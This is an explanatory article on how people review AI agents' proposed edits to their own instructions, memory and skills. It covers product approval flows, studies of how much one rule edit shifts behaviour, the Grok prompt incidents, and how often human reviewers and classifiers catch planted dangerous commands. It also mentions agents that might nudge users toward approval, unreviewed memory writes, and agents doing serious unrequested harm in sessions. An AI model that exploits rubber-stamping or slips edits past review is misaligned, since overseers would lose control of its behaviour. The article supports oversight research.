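# Human review of changes that AI agents propose to their own instructions

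## What are an AI agent's own instructions, and how do they get changed?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, with only loose human supervision. It may read files, run commands or search the web, and it chooses each action based on the last result. Before the task starts, the program gives the model the agent's instructions, which are saved text covering its role, the rules that apply, the user's preferences and how to do certain recurring jobs. People used to write nearly all of this text, but many agents now change it themselves by adding notes, rewording rules or deleting outdated entries.

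In human review, a person looks at the agent's proposed instruction change and accepts, edits or rejects it. Only some products include this step, and those differ in how much they show the reviewer.

### The texts that steer an agent

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless a program supplies it again. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a manual page for the programming agent Claude Code, every session begins with a fresh context window, the text the model can take in at one time. Anything that should last has to be stored outside the model so that the program can put it back into the window.

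An agent's first instructions are in its system prompt. Whoever builds or runs the agent writes this prompt, which sets the agent's role, tools and standing instructions. Nous Research's *Skills System*, the documentation for an agent named Hermes, describes a standing instruction to save any non-trivial workflow as new instructions for future use.

Memory consists of short notes that an agent keeps from earlier sessions. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reprints examples from ChatGPT, including "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation." This note describes a person, but it also works as an instruction because the model can read it before answering and fit the answer to it.

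Rule files hold instructions that a person or team keeps alongside a project. Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md, and other coding agents use AGENTS.md. Anthropic's examples include "Run `npm test` before committing" and, for only one part of the code, "All API endpoints must include input validation". Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, write similar lists. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quotes rules from these lists that range from "never use apologies" to advice on particular Python libraries.

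A skill is a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, that explains how to do one kind of job. The Hermes skill template has headings for when to use the skill, the procedure, known pitfalls and how to check the result. To save space, the model at first loads little more than each skill's name and a one-line description, such as "Our deployment runbook", and loads the rest when a task needs it.

Policies are rules that an organisation sets for everyone. An IT department can install a CLAUDE.md on every machine, and developers cannot exclude it, though they can exclude other rule files. Anthropic gives "Never push directly to main" as a sample line, where "main" is the shared, official copy of the code.

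All of this text is separate from the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to any text. Changing the weights takes training data and a lot of computing, and the result affects everyone who uses that model. Some research agents improve themselves this way. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) mentions SEAgent, which updates its own model by reinforcement learning, and contrasts it with systems such as Voyager and the EvoAgent system, which leave the model unchanged and write to a store of skills. Editing the text takes seconds. Anyone with write access can do it, including the agent, and anyone who kept the old version can compare the two and restore the old one.

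Written instructions also control an agent's behavior less reliably than weights or program code do. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats instruction files as context rather than enforced configuration, and that it may follow either of two contradictory rules. A user who must be certain that an action is blocked needs a hook, a script that the program runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model decides. A reviewer of a proposed rule therefore knows the exact words the model will receive but has to estimate how it will act on them.

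### Why agents propose edits

The simplest reason for an agent to change its instructions is to save the user from repeating themselves. Claude Code keeps notes on the user's role and working preferences, corrections they have made, approaches they have confirmed, deadlines, decisions, and where to find outside information. It leaves out anything it can work out from the code.

Failures also prompt changes. Hermes is meant to write a skill after it gets past errors or dead ends, or after the user corrects its approach. Programmers were making such changes themselves before agents did. Whenever an agent made a mistake, they built a lasting fix, such as a line in the instruction file. According to Zhang and colleagues, the engineer Mitchell Hashimoto named this practice harness engineering in 2026. They also describe AutoRefine, a research system that automates the process. It adopts a new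 rule or skill only after replay checks show that the change repairs the failures that prompted it and breaks nothing else. At that point, EvoAgent asks the user to confirm the change instead of relying on a test.

Prompt optimisation is more mechanical. A program scores the agent's answers against a marking scheme, tries a reworded prompt, scores the new answers and keeps whichever prompt scores higher. Zhang and colleagues cite work of this kind on a consumer assistant already in production, where a language model marks the answers and human ratings are used to calibrate it.

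Some edits are housekeeping, so an agent that keeps its own notes will remove text as well as add it. Claude Code, for example, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index at the start of a session. When the file nears that limit, the program sends the model a reminder to shorten it by merging or dropping stale entries. Past the limit, it returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the index.

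Even a simple addition can conflict with what is already there. Vaithilingam and colleagues give the example of a game design document in which one entry states that a ship's warp drive can exceed the speed of light, and another that the ship moves slowly and then suddenly at very high speed. If someone adds that no material can move faster than light, the new line contradicts the first entry. Whether it also contradicts the second depends on what "very high speed" meant, which only the person who wrote that entry can settle. The researchers see such cases as a reason to keep people involved when an agent's memory changes.

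### One proposal from trigger to later use

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has a feature in which all the stages are easy to see. It is experimental and off by default, according to Google's *Auto Memory*. In 2026 Google directed individual users of Gemini CLI to a successor, Antigravity CLI. Standard and Enterprise subscribers keep their access, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, and paid API keys still work, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026).

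Suppose a developer has walked the agent through the same release routine in several sessions. The next time the program starts, a background task scans the saved transcripts for sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten user messages.

A separate extraction agent then reads the promising sessions and, by default, drafts proposals only when the evidence is strong. It would draft a SKILL.md for the release routine, or a patch (a machine-readable list of lines to add and remove) for a recurring fact or preference. The draft goes into an inbox. The extraction agent cannot change the active memory files, the settings or the project's shared rule file.

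An on-screen message shows how many items are waiting. The developer types a command to open the inbox, where the items are grouped into new skills, skill updates and memory updates. The developer can read each new skill in full. A memory update appears as a textual diff, which shows the words or lines that differ between two versions, as in code review.

This is the approval step, where a change waits until a person accepts, edits or rejects it. The developer can discard the skill or promote it, either to the folder for this workspace or to a personal folder that serves every project. The developer therefore decides both whether to risk a mistake and how many projects it could affect.

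If the developer approves the change, the program applies it. It applies memory patches in full or not at all, and they take effect in the current session, while a promoted skill becomes available from the next one. When the developer asks for a release weeks later, the model finds a skill whose description matches, loads the file and follows it. An approved instruction determines how the agent approaches every later task it applies to, including tasks nobody had in mind during the review, whereas an approved command permits only one action.

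An agent can propose a bad change even when no attacker is involved. Google notes that the quality of the drafts depends on how well the model distinguishes a lasting pattern from a one-off incident. For example, the model could propose a workaround for a single broken server as a standing procedure.

### Four ways of writing a change

Gemini CLI waits for a decision. Other products write first and tell the user afterwards, or leave the user to go and look.

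Some changes happen silently, and ChatGPT is the largest example. When OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, the model added items to a list during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. A year later the company added a background process that compiles a memory from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, named after that process, announced a memory system built on it, first for paying users in the United States. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* dates the change to 4 June 2026 and quotes the company's reasons, which were that the old list often went stale, users had to manage updates by hand, and entries could contradict each other, such as one about training for a marathon and one about a sprained ankle. The new system revises entries by itself as time passes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a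 note that the user went.

Users can read and correct a summary of the result and, where the option exists, return to the old list. But OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the summary is a high-level view and may leave out details. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't remove the source. Users can therefore review a change only after it has been made, using a summary that may be incomplete.

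Dash and colleagues measured how many entries in ChatGPT's older memory list users had asked for. They studied 80 regular users, recruited through the research platform Prolific, who had obtained their own records from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated them. Sixty-five of the histories contained memory entries, 2,050 in all. The researchers traced each entry to the user's message that triggered it and searched that message for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request, and ChatGPT created the other 96% on its own.

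The 4% is a rough figure. A keyword search misses requests phrased in other words, and the search terms that the paper lists are all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The search can also overcount, because "save" and "store" can appear in messages that aren't such requests. The donors were also few and mostly American or European, and each had at least 100 conversations. But the main result would hold even if the search had missed four out of every five requests, since about 80% of the entries would still have had no request behind them.

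Entries that users did not request can still be accurate. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, rated 77% of the entries as direct statements or paraphrases of something the user had written, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some entries got low ratings only because the judge had no access to files that the user had uploaded. Others were guesses by ChatGPT. For example, one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That guess is probably right and hardly matters. Guessing could do more harm in the 7% of entries that contained health information or other data specially protected by European law. All these numbers describe the older list. OpenAI designed the background process to make memory less dependent on requests, so the share of entries that users ask for has probably not risen.

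**With a notice.** Claude Code's auto memory feature, which is on by default in local sessions, lets the agent write notes to a folder on the user's machine as it works. A line such as "Saved 2 memories" appears on the screen. The notes are plain text, and the user can open, edit or delete them with the `/memory` command. However, the notice gives only a count, and it appears while the agent is busy with something else. The user has to open the notes to see what was saved, and the agent doesn't wait for them to do so.

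Hermes, like Gemini CLI, can require a person's approval before a change takes effect. By default, Hermes writes skills without approval, including during a review that runs in the background after a turn. If the owner turns on the approval setting, every skill write waits in a pending folder. One command lists the pending changes with a one-line summary of each, another shows the full diff, and a third approves a change by its number, or all of them if given the word "all". On messaging apps, Hermes shortens the diff to fit a chat bubble, and Nous Research refers users to the command line for the rest. Someone answering from a phone could therefore approve a change after seeing only its opening lines.

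In all of these cases, the gate works as designed and a log of approvals would look the same whether the owner studies the diff or types "all" without opening it. The second habit is called rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without examining it enough to be able to reject it.

**Some instructions are changed by editing a file under version control.** Version control systems such as git store successive versions of a project's files, each with a short message, so that people can compare versions and restore earlier ones. A project's CLAUDE.md is normally kept in such a system because the team shares it along with the code. The user can ask Claude to add a line to it. An audit command also looks for outdated or conflicting instructions across the rule files and skills. It reports its findings with proposed edits and changes nothing until the user asks. Colleagues then receive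 the edit the same way they receive changes to the program. If the team requires a second person to read code before it enters the shared copy, that person reads the new rule too. Without that requirement, version control still records the edit and lets the team undo it, but doesn't ensure that anyone evaluates it.

### A system that mixes them

Self-improvement in EvoAgent, an assistant for companies in foreign trade, can alter only the user profile, long-term memory and skills, and each changes in a different way. What the user states outright goes straight into the profile, but an inference, such as a correction based on evidence from several conversations, appears as a suggestion for the user to confirm. The agent writes long-term memory with a tool, either at the user's request or when a reviewing agent goes over a finished session. It can propose skills but never write them directly,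 and the user sees every file that a proposal would write.

Zhang and colleagues give skills the strictest route because a skill can affect which tools the agent has, as well as inform it. A skill can name plugins, which the program then switches on. The program stores the proposal on a server and applies that stored copy, which guarantees that the text the user confirmed is the text that takes effect. If the skill has changed in the meantime, the program refuses the update. It also keeps one previous version so that a mistake can be undone. These protections are recent. In the first open-source release, only the user interface enforced the confirmation.

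The developers wrote 55 automated tests of the proposal mechanism, and all pass. They did not study what users do with it, so their work doesn't show whether the people who confirm skills read them. Their reported gain of about 28% in answer quality comes from an earlier business version and compares the whole system with a bare model, so it doesn't measure the effect of the approval step. Although skills need confirmation, the reviewing agent can write a line into long-term memory without it, and the model may later read that line alongside a skill that the user examined with care.

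### What would make approval a judgment

The tests on EvoAgent establish that a change cannot pass without a click, but not how much protection the click provides. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) raise the same doubt about agents in general. They examined the interfaces of 22 agent systems and identified six design patterns that a regulator might require, including memory that users can inspect and edit, and rules that users set for when the agent must ask. They favour both, but warn that making a person watch an agent does not guarantee attention, and that an agent might subtly nudge its user towards saying yes. They base these arguments on the interfaces, without measuring how users behave, and focus more on actions on sensitive websites and requests for permission than on edits to instructions. The concern readily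 applies to those edits too, but experiments are needed to show how large the problem is.

Suppose a rule file contains the line "Run the tests before committing", and the agent proposes to add "when time allows". The diff is only three words long and easy to read, but to have a reason to reject it, the reviewer has to notice that it makes a requirement optional and picture the commits that will go untested. Accepting the change is a judgment, even if it is a poor one, only if the reviewer has done both and not just seen three harmless-looking words. What must a reviewer see and do for their approval to be a judgment?

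## How much can one edit to the instructions change what the agent does?

To approve "when time allows", a reviewer has to predict how the agent will behave. That prediction matters only if short edits change what agents do, and some change it a great deal. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new versions of the same skills. Adding one rule typically raised the share of answers that followed it from about 25% to 66%, counting only requests where the rule was needed. Many other edits had no detectable effect.

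### Old and new versions of the same skill

Wang and colleagues started from a public collection of 138,133 skill files and rebuilt the edit history of a sample. In that sample, 3,159 skills had at least two versions, and the first and last versions differed in 2,608 of them. In 55% of those 2,608 skills, the edits added or deleted a rule or procedure, meaning a "must" or "never" line, a conditional rule or a numbered step. The true share is probably higher, because the program that sorted the lines missed most constraints and conditionals in a hand-checked sample.

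Of the commits (saved sets of changes) behind these revisions, 37.6% carried the signature of an AI agent or bot. A signature shows that an agent or bot was involved in the change, but not whose idea it was or whether anyone reviewed it. The same change should still have the same effect when an agent proposes it, since a model reads the same words whoever wrote them, but agents may propose a different mix of changes.

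To test a revision, the researchers looked for an added line that gave an order and named something concrete, such as a command or a file path. One such line required a note-taking agent to read the project index at `knowledge/projects/_index.md`. A language model then wrote a realistic request that required following the rule but didn't mention it. Here, the request was to file a note about marketing strategy in the right project folder. Sixteen models each answered the request five times with the old skill text and five times with the new, and a program checked each answer for the path. The path appeared in none of the 80 answers based on the old text and in 43 of the 80 based on the new text.

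Across 300 requests of this kind, the new text raised compliance by 41 percentage points on average. The 16 models tested were fairly small models whose weights anyone can download, but compliance rose about as much in five commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a smaller set of requests.

Two versions of a skill can differ in many lines, and a model can pass the check just by repeating a path it has seen, so the researchers tested several artificial versions on four of the models. Adding only the new rule to the old text produced about two thirds of the full effect, while adding unrelated text to match the revision's length had no detectable effect. Stating the rule also scored 15 points higher than a sentence that only named the command or path.

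Most of the gain came from commands and paths that the old skill had not mentioned. Where the old skill already contained them, compliance rose by only 8 points. On eight models, removing a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points.

### From a single answer to an agent at work

An agent can mention the right command without running it, so Wang and colleagues also gave four agents 80 tasks in an isolated copy of each repository. With the new text, the agents took the required action 23 percentage points more often on average. The finished work improved less clearly. People who did not know which version an agent had used judged the work of three agents and rated the work correct 10 percentage points more often with the new text. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the increase was 6 percentage points, which was not clearly different from zero.

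In those runs, the program put the whole skill into the prompt. When the researchers let the agents load the skill on demand, as products usually do, the average gain in required actions fell to 12 points. That is about half the earlier gain, although the data are compatible with anything from 28% to 75% of it.

A new rule helps only if the agent sees it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen 3.5-27B opened the skill in almost nine out of ten runs, but the test system displayed only the first and last 2,000 characters of a file, so the new rule was visible in only about 70% of reads. Some of the lost benefit is due to this limit, and a product that displays whole files would probably lose less. Once they had read the rule, Sonnet took the required action in 88% of runs and Qwen in 61%. Sonnet kept its full gain when it loaded skills on demand, while the three open models kept about 38%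 of theirs.

All of these effects apply only to requests that need the rule, because the researchers wrote the test requests that way. To estimate how often real work needs the rule, they sampled later commits that touched the same skill's files, and an annotator checked 100 of them. About 25% needed it, with a plausible range of 14% to 40%. If a rule has no effect the rest of the time, its average effect on such work falls to about 10 points in single answers and 6 points in agents' actions. A reviewer who tries a new rule on one everyday task will most likely see no difference, even if the rule matters a lot when it's needed.

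The test set also under-represents prohibitions, conditional rules and limits on permissions, which are among the edits a reviewer would most want to understand. A program can search an answer for a file path, but it cannot easily tell whether an agent respected a condition or refrained from doing something, so "when time allows" would not have qualified.

### The Grok incidents

Some of the clearest evidence on edits to broad rules of conduct comes from accidents. Several involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. People, not Grok, edited the chatbot's instructions, so the incidents show what a short edit can do and how review can fail, but not what kind of edit an agent would propose.

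In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). xAI let users read the prompt, so they noticed the instruction, and the company removed it.

A more serious case followed on 14 May, when someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, according to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another had asked about a baseball player's salary history, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized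 modification'*.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it. The company promised to publish its prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Two months later, in the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers were still asking which checks it had put in place.

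xAI traced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler from its chatbot Grok to an update of the surrounding program code on 7 July 2025, which brought a set of discarded instructions back into the prompt for 16 hours. Its engineers ran experiments, including ones that removed parts of the instructions, to find the lines responsible. They named three in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts and threads.

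This is the company's own account, and other prompt changes were under way at the time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that new instructions told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, but xAI did not name that edit as the cause of the July replies. There is outside evidence that short edits shifted Grok's answers. The Decoder reported that the New York Times put the same questions to Grok under successive prompts, and that by 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of them. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the edits did not work equally well on every topic.

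In May, the edit bypassed review. A reviewer who saw an order to give a set response on one political topic would probably have objected, so the remedy was to make sure that someone saw it. That would have helped less in July. A careful reader might have questioned the line about offending people, but advice to understand the tone of a post looks sensible for a chatbot and does harm only when the post itself is vile. The code that assembled the prompt also added the old lines without anyone having to edit the prompt file. To catch them, a reviewer would have had to see the complete text that the model was about to receive.

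### Why instruction text is harder to review than code

Code reviewers have tools that reviewers of prose lack. A compiler, which translates a program into a form the machine can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules, and automated tests fail when a function returns the wrong result. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, points out that rule files have no fixed format to check against and no built-in way to confirm that the agent has followed them. Unless a team builds such checks, an agent may ignore an instruction without anyone noticing.

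Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, compared automated checks with written rules in a personal repository. Without an automated check, an agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs. With one, the check rejected the outdated files and listed the errors, and the agent corrected them in both runs that it completed. A written rule about estimating how long tasks would take made no difference to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave inflated estimates in two of three runs both with and without the rule. With so few runs, these results are only suggestive, but they show why a correctly worded rule is weaker evidence than a passing test.

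It is also hard to know which other rules an edit will affect. Any sentence in a rule file may change the meaning of any other without mentioning it. For instance, "Keep answers short" can undercut a rule fifty lines away that requires the agent to explain every risk. Distant parts of a program can interact too, but programmers can often trace the connections by following names and function calls.

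Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, calculated how many tests it would take to check thoroughly which rules can be removed. If two rules secure the same result, removing either one appears harmless but removing both causes a failure, so testing rules one at a time gives the wrong answer. A maintainer would have to test combinations of rules, and each additional rule doubles the number of combinations. The median file in the sample had 39 instructions, which makes about 550 billion combinations. Knowing why someone wrote a rule makes that search unnecessary, which is one reason programmers leave comments in code, but only 0.9% of the instructions in the sample recorded a reason.

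Even good tests can miss an effect that appears only in some cases. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to make a new model less wordy by adding two sentences to Claude Code's system prompt. These instructed the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. A broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the sentences four days after release, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The sentences had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so a reviewer could not have found the whole problem by reading them alone.

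Code can also have faults that appear only in rare cases. In the same post, Anthropic describes a programming bug that got past several human and automated reviews and affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. But a reviewer who knows the conditions will see such a bug recur on every turn. An instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next, as when the models gave the path to the project index in 43 of 80 answers, so a reviewer can learn little from one successful run.

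Mistakes in instructions also tend to stay. Chakrabarti followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti estimates that about three quarters of instructions are never deleted unless someone rewrites the whole file.

An agent that edits its own instructions will build on whatever is already there. Chakrabarti had language models maintain a prompt through repeated rounds, telling them what had failed but not which rule had caused it. In one case, an instruction to put two blank lines between paragraphs failed, and the model then asked for three. More capable models added more instructions. Claude Opus 5 ended up with 6.7 times as many as the reference prompt, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with 1.7 times as many.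 In a longer run, prompts grew to about three times the necessary size when the models left no notes, but stayed close to that size when each rule had a comment giving its reason.

### Edits that appear to do nothing

Many edits have no measurable effect, so close review may often be wasted. Wang and colleagues found that compliance with a skill's existing rules changed by less than 2 points when a revision altered only prose or examples. When a revision added a rule that named a command or path, they detected an improvement in only 58% of the combinations of rule and model they tested, and no change in compliance in 20%. Some of the rules with no detectable effect described what the models already did, and the models did not follow others.

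McMillan's results also count against the idea that rules constantly interfere with each other. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, the agent had to begin every function it wrote with a particular comment. McMillan varied the length of the rule file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction around, spread the surrounding text over several files and even added a contradictory instruction. None of these changes detectably affected compliance, although it differed by 26 points between two of the coding tasks. The instruction did work, since the comment never appeared in sessions without it. But the rule was simple and exact, and other text may more easily disturb broad advice about tone or length.

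Rules can also become unnecessary. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed old mistakes on a newer model, and in three of the four tasks it completed, the mistake did not return with or without the fix. Only one of those three tested the removal of a written rule. A few lines may also produce most of a file's effect. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a rule file with 16 sections cut the length of a model's code by more than half. One section on brevity accounted for 62 characters of the saving, while four sections on process and budgets together saved nothing.

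A reviewer should therefore expect many proposals to change little and a few to change a lot. A new command or path in the file is a fair sign that behaviour will change, while rewording an existing rule will usually make little difference. But the lines that xAI blamed and the word limits that Anthropic withdrew contained no commands or paths. The tests of prose-only revisions would not have caught them either, because they measured only whether models still followed an existing rule. Anthropic's own first tests had also found nothing wrong.

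## How often do people catch a harmful proposal when asked to approve it?

In a test with 1,053 paid testers, only about one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In two smaller experiments with other tasks, people caught about 40% and 60% of the bad proposals. None of these people were reviewing changes to an agent's instructions, so the figures only partly apply here.

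### Why an approval rate proves little

Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to its instructions and one of them is harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 99, and someone who approves everything without looking approves 100. Their approval rates differ by one percentage point, although only the perfect reviewer catches the harmful change. A third reviewer, who approves the harmful change and mistakenly rejects a sound one, also approves 99.

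Two other numbers do distinguish these reviewers. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer rejects or corrects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that a reviewer rejects. A test must measure both, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a trade-off between missed dangerous actions and false alarms in an automatic classifier, a model that approves or blocks commands in the user's place. The classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecked whatever the first had blocked, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

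Nobody can calculate a catch rate from an ordinary approval log, because the log doesn't record which proposals were harmful. To measure the rate, someone can plant a test change, a deliberately bad but harmless proposal, among the real ones and record whether the reviewer stops it. If the reviewer approves it, the program discards it. Proposals already found to be sound can be used in the same way to measure the false alarm rate.

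Small tests of this kind give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If a team plants 20 bad changes and its reviewers catch 14, the measured catch rate is 70%. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of planted changes. In this example it is about 20 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 90%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 48% to 85%. The classifier's 17% miss rate, measured on 52 actions, has an interval of about 9% to 30%.

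Halving the margin of error takes four times as many planted changes. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, since reviewers with a true catch rate of 86% would still catch 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. If one proposal in 20 is planted, reviewers have to check 400 proposals to see 20 planted ones, which is easier for a team or a vendor than for a single user.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

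Anthropic hired its testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

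Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, which is 13.6%. With so many people the 95% interval is narrow, at about 12% to 16%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that it allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
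| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone would have stopped 937 commands, and human review alone would have stopped 143. Using both would have stopped 943, a gain of 0.6 percentage points over the classifier alone.

People also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, refusing only 5% of them compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. When two checks tend to miss the same things, adding the second helps less than its own catch rate suggests.

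Testers caught about 17% of planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these rates compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways that explain part of the drop.

The result also calls for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why the classifier would become the default. Its post gives no examples of the planted commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers may have been careless because their own files weren't at risk, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

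Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the testers. If they had also refused 13% of ordinary commands, a catch rate of 13.6% would mean they couldn't tell dangerous commands from safe ones. That is unlikely if they behaved like Claude Code's users, who reject only 3% of permission prompts, but the testers were a different group in a different setting. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that people cannot safely approve actions every few steps, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

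Instruction changes should be easier to review than commands in some ways. A command prompt interrupts a task, while a proposal in an inbox like Gemini CLI's waits until the user opens it. Proposals to change instructions are probably much rarer too. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and "when time allows" looks harmless. Nobody can adjust the 13.6% figure for these differences to get an estimate for instruction changes. Still, an approval step can work as designed and fail to catch about six out of seven clearly dangerous commands.

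### Prompts and plans in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. Anthropic says most of the commands are probably safe, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but we can't tell from the rate alone. If 3% of commands should be refused and users refused exactly those, the approval rate would also be 97%.

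Users' settings are better evidence that people want fewer decisions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. A catch rate covers only the proposals that people review. If a quarter of dangerous commands never produced a prompt, reviewers who caught 13.6% of the rest would stop only about 10% overall.

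Bypassed prompts also appear in reports of real damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. They counted the user's review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports fall in both groups). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it also approves any code inside that file. A catch rate can't be calculated from these reports, because people rarely complain publicly about a command they refused.

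Anthropic also looked for harm that got through, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the classifier.

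The comparison favours the classifier, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Both percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged more trivial matters in one mode, the share of serious cases would be lower in that mode even if the amount of harm were the same.

When Claude Code shows users a plan of what it intends to do before it starts, they reject it 39% of the time, thirteen times the rate for permission prompts. People may judge better when they understand what they are looking at. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted because it is written in ordinary language, but they have to work out what a shell command would do before they can judge it.

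The rejection rates, 39% for plans and 3% for commands, may differ because plans need revision more often. A user might reject a safe, competent plan to ask for one closer to what they had in mind. Perfect reviewers would produce the same rates if 39% of plans and 3% of commands deserved rejection.

Developers' reasons for intervening while an agent works suggest that this second explanation accounts for a good part of the gap. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-five percent said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach is wrong or too complicated. Both problems would show in a plan. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason.

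The 39% figure shows at least that Claude Code users don't approve everything they are shown. Testing whether they also judge plans better would require planting flawed plans among sound ones. The answer would matter for instruction changes because, like plans, they describe future behaviour in prose, though they can reach the user as a short request in the middle of other work.

### Experiments in which people caught more

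*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured something close to both rates. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

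Thirty-four of the participants had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and about 6% of the necessary ones. Their overall approval rate works out to about 73%, but a reader couldn't infer either blocking rate from that number alone.

Approval depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task hadn't called for it, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Going beyond a task isn't always harmful, and many people would welcome the phone call. Excluding the phone call raises the catch rate to about 68%.

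The way the program asked also seemed to matter. In a second group, a model approved some routine actions and passed the rest to the participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 54% of those seven. A third group first wrote standing rules for types of action, mostly choosing to have the program ask them each time. When it asked about an action that went too far, they blocked it only 33% of the time. Their own rules determined which actions they were asked about, so this figure is only loosely comparable with the others. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, even though the third group let through the most.

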